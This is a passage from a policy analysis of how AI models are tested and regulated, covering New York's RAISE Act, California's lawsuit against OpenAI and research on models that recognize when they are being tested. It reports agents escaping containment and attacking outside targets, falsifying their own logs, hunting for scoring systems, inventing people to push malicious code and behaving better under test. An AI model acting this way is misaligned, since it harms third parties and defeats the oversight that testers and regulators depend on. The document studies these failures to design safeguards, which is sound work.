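New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the act's text with language close to California's.

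A ban on "unreasonable risk" would have been hard to enforce, for the same reasons that "reasonable" data security was in the LabMD case, but it would have given the state a way to object to a model that passed its developer's own lenient test. Under the amended law, as in California, the attorney general must show that the developer broke a promise, failed to publish something or misled people.

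New York's rules still differ from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write further rules. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Congress and the attempts to override the states

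The federal bill that comes closest to requiring a true pre-deployment test is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models and would bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not need a passing score to release a model. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill.

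Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, introducing a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits (Reason, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). Enforcing the ban would require testing models for those traits. The bill has not become law.

Congress has also considered overriding the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that fall with the annual defense bill. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the provision, arguing that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new ones. The defense act passed without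 the provision.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order led to the FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026.

Congress has had trouble reaching a compromise. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who favors a single national standard, spent part of 2026 preparing an AI bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he would not co-sponsor it, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

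New York largely copied California's AI law, so a developer that writes one good framework can probably use most of it in both states. Supporters of a federal override say that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules, which is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general but a weak objection to these two. Overriding them without a federal replacement would leave American developers with no evaluation duty except the European one.

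### Government testing by invitation

The United States and Britain have specialist bodies that test the most capable models. The US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which also runs the face recognition tests. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. Neither can legally require a developer to submit a model, so developers decide whether to give access before release, and how much.

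OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with government institutes and private evaluators, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as release candidates. Later training can add dangers that tests of an early version would miss, but testing only the final version may leave too little time to fix anything.

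The private evaluators often have the same kind of arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams have tested its models before release since GPT-4, using their own methods. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, help plan laboratory work, or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI decided which outside teams to invite.

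NIST publicly ranks face recognition products on accuracy, but nobody publicly ranks all the leading models on dangerous abilities, and publishing some of the results would help attackers. Testing a model requires permission unless its developer has released its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with enough computers can then test it, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

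### Assessors inside the companies

Testing a model shortly before release also misses what it does inside the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more control over what it wrote than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start operating on a small scale without permission. It did not think the agents could make such an operation hard to shut down, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

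Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that six METR staff members had received access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. METR writes its own reports. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

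OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

These assessors may learn much more than Guidehouse did about Meta's housing ads. Because they can publish, a company also can't keep their warnings private and ignore them, as Rite Aid could. But when a company asks for a delay in publication, an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree. A finding about a dangerous model is much less useful to the public if it appears after the model's release.

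The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't end the arrangement. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors or to act on what they find. A company could make the commitment more binding by including it in the framework that SB 53 requires. It would then break state law if it dropped the assessors without first changing the framework.

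### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions. Hugging Face said that the agents seemed to be looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and that they had reached five customer datasets.

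In this incident, OpenAI was evaluating its models for a dangerous ability, as the EU requires, and the evaluation caused the harm. That is a problem for any rule that treats evaluation purely as a safeguard.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The company also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's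 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Testers have good reason to remove safeguards for some tests. If a model refuses to hack, they learn little about how well it could hack if someone got around the refusal. But testing without safeguards requires stronger containment and closer monitoring, and the state says OpenAI had neither. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety plan.

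OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying when agents act against instructions. OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organizations and would keep working with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

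The state disputes that last point. Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

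Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups prepared a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents also tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. An injunction in that case could apply to all five competitors. But California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

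### Could the court order testing?

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end what he calls a public nuisance. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. The published accounts of his requests mention no testing program, outside assessor or pass mark.

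The penalties depend on how the court counts violations:

| If each of these is one violation | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|
| 80 losses of control | $400,000 |
| 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack | $88 million |
| 1 million customers misled about safety (an invented number) | $5 billion |

The court could still order testing. California's unfair competition law lets a judge make any order necessary to prevent the unlawful practice, and an order to end a nuisance can require a company to take specific steps. Since the alleged failure was unsafe testing, the most natural order would require OpenAI to show that its test environment can contain a dangerous model before putting one inside, and to monitor the agents while they run. An order to run more evaluations of the models would not address the complaint, and could make matters worse if containment was still poor.

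Detailed terms are more likely to come from a settlement than a trial, because a judge would struggle to reproduce the long technical negotiations behind Meta's age-check limits. California has bargained with OpenAI before. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described concessions won during the company's restructuring, including one to ensure that "safety will be prioritized." A judge would find that wording hard to enforce. A duty to report every escape within a fixed number of hours would be much easier to enforce, and it would address the dispute over the incidents that OpenAI did not disclose.

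The suit's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law, so a company that ignored its SB 53 framework could face claims under both that law and SB 53.

The table gives the answers to the five questions for a large developer under each regime. In California and New York, the developer only has to follow its own plan when it chooses tests and decides what counts as passing.

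| | What is measured | What counts as passing | Who tests | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risks, including four named ones | Developer's own tiers, which the AI Office can challenge | Developer, usually with outsiders; AI Office if it chooses | AI Office; public gets limited summaries | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
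| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, **by the developer's own plan** | **Developer's own plan** | Developer; outsiders if its plan says so | Public gets summaries; state gets summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million for breaking the plan |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California, **by the developer's own plan** | **Developer's own plan** | Developer; outsiders if its plan says so | Public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
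| US federal law | No required evaluation | None | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | Nothing specific to evaluation |
| US and UK government testing | Whatever the agency and developer agree | None | Government specialists | Developer and agency; sometimes the public | Developer decides |
| Embedded assessors | Whatever their access and agreed scope allow | None set by law | METR at Anthropic; four groups at OpenAI | Public, after any redactions or delay | Developer decides |

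## Which features of these orders carry over to general-purpose models?

A legislature that wanted stricter rules than California's or New York's could adapt most of the procedures in the Rite Aid order, Meta's age-check judgment and NIST's tests to general-purpose models. A numerical pass mark is much harder to borrow, because there is no agreed limit on how often a model may cause a rare but severe harm, and because a model may detect that it is being tested. Testing just before release can also be too late. In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside targets while OpenAI and a British government institute were still testing them.

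| Feature | Existing example | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test material | NIST's face recognition tests | Yes, if neither the developer nor the model can reach it |
| Outside testers with raw data | Meta's age-check judgment | Yes, but few people can do the work |
| Detailed records | Workado order | Yes, if the model can't edit them |
| Regular retesting | Rite Aid order | Yes, with retests after major changes |
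| Certificates from named executives | Rite Aid and Facebook orders | Yes, for facts an executive can check |
| Shutdown after a failure | Rite Aid order | Only while the developer controls the model |
| Maximum error rate | Meta's age-check judgment | Only for errors that testers can define and count |
| Realistic test conditions | Rite Aid order | Only for a specified use |
| Testing before deployment | Rite Aid order | Yes, but it must start before internal use |

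### Hidden tests

NIST keeps its test photographs hidden from developers. Tests of language models need this protection even more, because developers train the models on large amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks without having seen the answers, but the answers to a fifth of them were in its training data. It would score about 44%, since it gets the leaked fifth right and 30% of the rest. In a test of dangerous abilities, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a leak could make it look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake.

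Keeping test questions secret is harder for outside testers of general-purpose models than for NIST, which runs vendors' software itself. These testers usually send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. A rule could forbid recording the questions or let the tester run the model on separate machines. Developers could fairly object that they can't challenge a result without seeing the questions. The tester could respond by publishing each set of questions once it has a replacement.

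A model may also go looking for the hidden material. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test would score them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Testers therefore have to keep the scoring system out of a capable agent's reach as well as out of its training data.

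### Outside testers with raw access

That investigation, which METR organized, also illustrates what outsiders can learn with raw access and what limits them when they have it only by invitation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the three researchers spent six days there, and the company gave them about 1,300 full records of what agents had done and reasoned. They received a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

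Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access, like the one in Meta's age-check judgment, has less reason to worry about being invited back. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation needs the ability to run the models involved, complete records of the incident, and interviews with staff.

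The shortage of qualified testers is a serious objection. Three people could not read 1,300 very long records and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A rule requiring this kind of work for every new model would probably produce superficial reports. It would be better to require the work only for the most capable models and for serious incidents.

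The researchers used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That amount equals 0.08% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 2% for a startup with $20 million in revenue. A fee on large developers could pay for public testers to examine smaller companies' models when there is reason to. It would also stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers.

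### Records, retests and signatures

Workado has to keep its test data and its reasons for choosing its methods. A model developer would also need to record the exact version it tested, the tools, instructions and number of attempts it gave the model, and any runs the testers discarded.

Good records let a company look for problems it missed at the time. After learning of security incidents during its own tests, Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about but no others as serious.

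But AI agents can tamper with records, which face recognition software does not do. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. A record-keeping rule for agents therefore has to require logs that the agent can't change. Keeping records of ordinary use also raises a privacy objection, because they contain customers' code and correspondence. Developers could keep complete records of tests but only samples of customer use, with the customers' consent and a date for deletion.

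A yearly retest, as in the Rite Aid order, is too slow for products that developers update every few weeks. But running every test after every update would be expensive and could delay urgent security fixes. One compromise is to run a short test after each update, and the full set only if the score worsens by more than a stated margin. Developers should compare each score with that of the last fully tested version. Otherwise, with a margin of 2 percentage points, five updates that each worsened the score by 1.5 points would add up to 7.5 points without triggering a full test.

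Requiring an executive's signature costs even a small developer almost nothing. An executive can honestly certify that the company ran the required tests, kept the unfavorable results and reported every known case of an agent escaping its test environment, but not that a model is safe. The first three claims are clearly true or false, so a regulator could prove that a certificate was wrong.

### Switching off a model

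Rite Aid would have had to shut down a system whose risks it could not control. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can also shut it down, or take a smaller step such as cutting off the model's internet access. But thousands of other products may depend on the model. A regulator may hesitate to order a shutdown that would hurt so many customers, and the developer will know it. A rule could list the steps in advance, from removing one tool to withdrawing the model, so that customers have time to arrange a substitute.

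No such order works after a developer has released a model's weights. Other people will have copied them, and the developer can't delete the copies. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

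For these models, a tester should try to undo the safeguards before release, and the pass mark should be stricter because the developer can't correct a mistake afterward. Universities and small companies release many harmless models, so a legislature would need to limit this duty to models above some level of ability or computing power.

### An error rate nobody has agreed on

A face matcher has one task, and a tester who knows who is in two photographs can check whether the software was right. A general-purpose model can write software and answer medical questions, and many of its answers have no single correct version.

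Even when everyone agrees that an outcome is harmful, such as an attack on a stranger's computer, it has no accepted maximum rate. No test can prove that an agent meets the obvious limit, zero. Suppose an agent takes a severe unauthorized action once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching one. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, they should expect about 100 such actions each day.

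A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of UK AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise. The agents had a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in routine work such as editing a spreadsheet.

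Low scores are also hard to interpret because they may reflect weak testing. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A tester who allows only one attempt could therefore report much less danger than one who allows 50, even though the model is the same. Better tools or instructions can raise the score further. A rule can require a minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget, but testing has no natural stopping point. One reasonable choice is to match the resources of the attackers the rule is meant to stop.

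The Rite Aid order required tests under conditions that "materially replicate" actual use. This made sense for one chain of stores with its own cameras and watchlist, but customers of a general-purpose model add their own tools and instructions. Ten optional tools can produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 common sets of instructions would bring the total to 20,480. The developer could test the most common and most dangerous combinations. A rule could require a customer that adds a risky tool, such as access to a payment system, to test its own version, as the FTC expected Rite Aid to do with its vendors' software.

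### Models that recognize a test

Like Volkswagen's engine software, a language model can behave better during a test than afterward, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness."

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI, and used the questions that worked best for that model. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older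 ones.

Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which tested nine models on 1,000 records. The best score was 83% overall and 95% for agents' work. The two studies used different records, so comparing their figures does not show whether models have improved.

Because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, many developers count how often models mention testing in their reasoning. This count can be misleading. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterward, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but spontaneously mentioned being in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A regulator that counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness of testing had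 fallen by about four-fifths.

Examining a model's internal activity may not avoid this problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones by the activity they produced in each of six models. Detecting whether a model noticed a test on a particular occasion is harder. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add the symbol § to its answer when it believed it was in a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

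This should have been an easy case, because the model relied on obvious clues. In one setting, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of its answers in real users' chats, and only 5% of its answers to requests in a common safety test. It was therefore much better at recognizing exams than safety tests.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in half the episodes, the measured rate would be about 32%. If suspicion caused the difference and the model never suspected a test in real use, the real rate would be 39%. But the model may have been more suspicious in the most obviously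 dangerous situations, where it would have been careful anyway. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation, guessed the testers expected it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, tested for a causal effect by altering models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Making one model less aware roughly doubled how often it complied with harmful requests. A different model complied more often when made more aware, perhaps because it treated the requests as having no real consequences. Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

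*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. Li and colleagues want developers to report awareness scores next to their safety results. A rule could sensibly require this, but setting a maximum score would be premature because the paper's measurements depend on models answering honestly, and nobody has tested whether the models do.

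Testers can also make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized tasks from records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had another AI model imitate the user and the computer's responses. When shown a real session and a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, every model that took this test rated them as more test-like than real sessions.

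Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they studied, but they warn that they might have missed a model that would sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it.

### When testing causes the harm

A model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. The attack on Hugging Face began with an OpenAI experiment in which tens of thousands of agents tried to break into software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned to them were usually the first to look for ways to cheat. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then began exchanging messages, and hundreds joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

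Later that month, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

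UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules. The unauthorized actions began on July 25, and the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28. They stopped the tests within an hour, but nobody had been watching the agents live. Anthropic's four incidents also came from a faulty setup, in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access although the test environment was online.

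An agent that attacks a real person may have believed that the person was part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by replaying the UK AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if a model seems to think it is in a simulation. A regulator can therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because a model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well but no good excuse for attacking someone.

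A rule therefore needs conditions for the tests themselves. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way. That last check takes little effort, and impossible or faulty tasks contributed to both July incidents. But an agent without internet access may look less capable than it is. Testers can give it access to selected sites instead, though they may still underestimate what it could do with full access.

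Testing duties also need to begin before a developer uses a model internally. The California Department of Justice alleges that experimental OpenAI agents gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The EU's rules cover development, and California requires summaries of risks from internal use, but neither requires an agent to pass a test before the company uses it internally. Testing every experimental version would greatly slow research. A narrower rule could let developers experiment freely in a sealed environment and require a full test before an agent can reach important systems or the internet.

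### A testing clause for a coding agent

A legislature could make the Rite Aid order's phrase about realistic conditions more precise by writing a separate clause for each major use. The clause below, which covers coding agents, is invented, as are its numbers.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Timing | Test before the agent can act outside a sealed environment, for staff or customers. Repeat after retraining or adding a new type of tool. |
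| Measure | Count tasks in which the agent contacts outsiders, uses passwords nobody gave it, changes files outside the project or alters its own records without permission. |
| Test material | Use 3,000 tasks sampled from the past 90 days of real use, with customers' usual tools and instructions, and 1,000 secret tasks with an impossible goal or a tempting shortcut. |
| Pass mark | Allow no violations in the real tasks and at most 4 in the secret ones. |
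| Tester | Use an outside body that the regulator approves and that can run the model and read full transcripts. |
| Disclosure | Send the regulator everything. Publish the number of tasks and violations, the tools used, and how well the model recognized the tests. |
| Consequence | Keep the agent in the sealed environment until it passes. Publish every attempt, including failures. |

As with the volunteers sent into a shop, finding no violations in 3,000 tasks supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate for tasks of that kind. Four violations in 1,000 secret tasks would support a limit of 1%. An agent that broke the rules as often as Mythos 5 did in the UK AISI exercise would be expected to commit about 210 violations in those tasks and would have practically no chance of passing.

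The test would sometimes reject a good agent. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of committing at least one violation in the 3,000 real tasks. Developers will want another try, but repeated tries also help bad agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of a clean result in one test, but about a 40% chance of at least one clean result in ten tests. The regulator could combine the results of all attempts unless the developer had changed the agent in between.

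If running and checking each task cost $10, the whole test would cost $40,000, which most companies selling a coding agent could afford. A new company with no customers would have no real tasks to sample, so it might need a shared set from the tester.

People would still have to use judgment. If a customer tells an agent to "get the tests passing" and it deletes a failing test, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it had permission. The tester could reduce such disputes by writing down what each task allows before the agent starts. Someone would also have to decide which tools are usual and how tempting the shortcuts should be.

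Setting the pass mark also takes judgment. At a million tasks a day, a violation rate just under 1 in 1,000 would allow nearly 1,000 violations daily. Most might be trivial edits, but under the clause an unwanted edit counts the same as an attack on a stranger. A separate ban on severe violations would help, if the legislature could define "severe." The clause also doesn't cover dangers unrelated to coding, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon.

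### Precise tests now, or broader duties first

The main reason to write precise tests now is enforcement. The LabMD and Bayer cases suggest that a regulator will struggle to punish a company for inadequate testing if the rule does not define what is adequate. Waiting for better measurements also leaves developers' own plans as the standard, and developers have little reason to propose a strict one. The first number can be imperfect, as in the diesel engine settlement, which let Mack start with a loose limit and tightened it later.

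Supporters of broader duties can point out that the measurements are unsettled. Li and colleagues found that using the wrong questions could lower a model's awareness score by up to 8 percentage points, and that changing which AI model produced the real-use records could change the ranking of the models under test. A legal limit based on such a score might punish a developer for the tester's choices. A precise target can also misdirect effort, as when Meta met its housing-ad targets while its ads reached fewer people. A general duty to evaluate and reduce serious risks would still apply when a model caused a kind of harm that the tests did not cover.

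The argument for precise rules is stronger where people can see and count the failures. A regulator can already require that testers watch dangerous tests live, that agents be unable to edit their logs, and that developers report escapes within a fixed number of hours. It can also set provisional limits on unauthorized actions by coding agents. It has no comparable basis for deciding what score on a biology test makes a model too dangerous to release, so a broad duty is better there, provided the regulator can run its own tests.

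A broad duty meant to last only until measurement improves could become permanent. To prevent this, the legislature could require the regulator to review each undefined risk every two years and either set a numerical standard or publish its reasons for not setting one.
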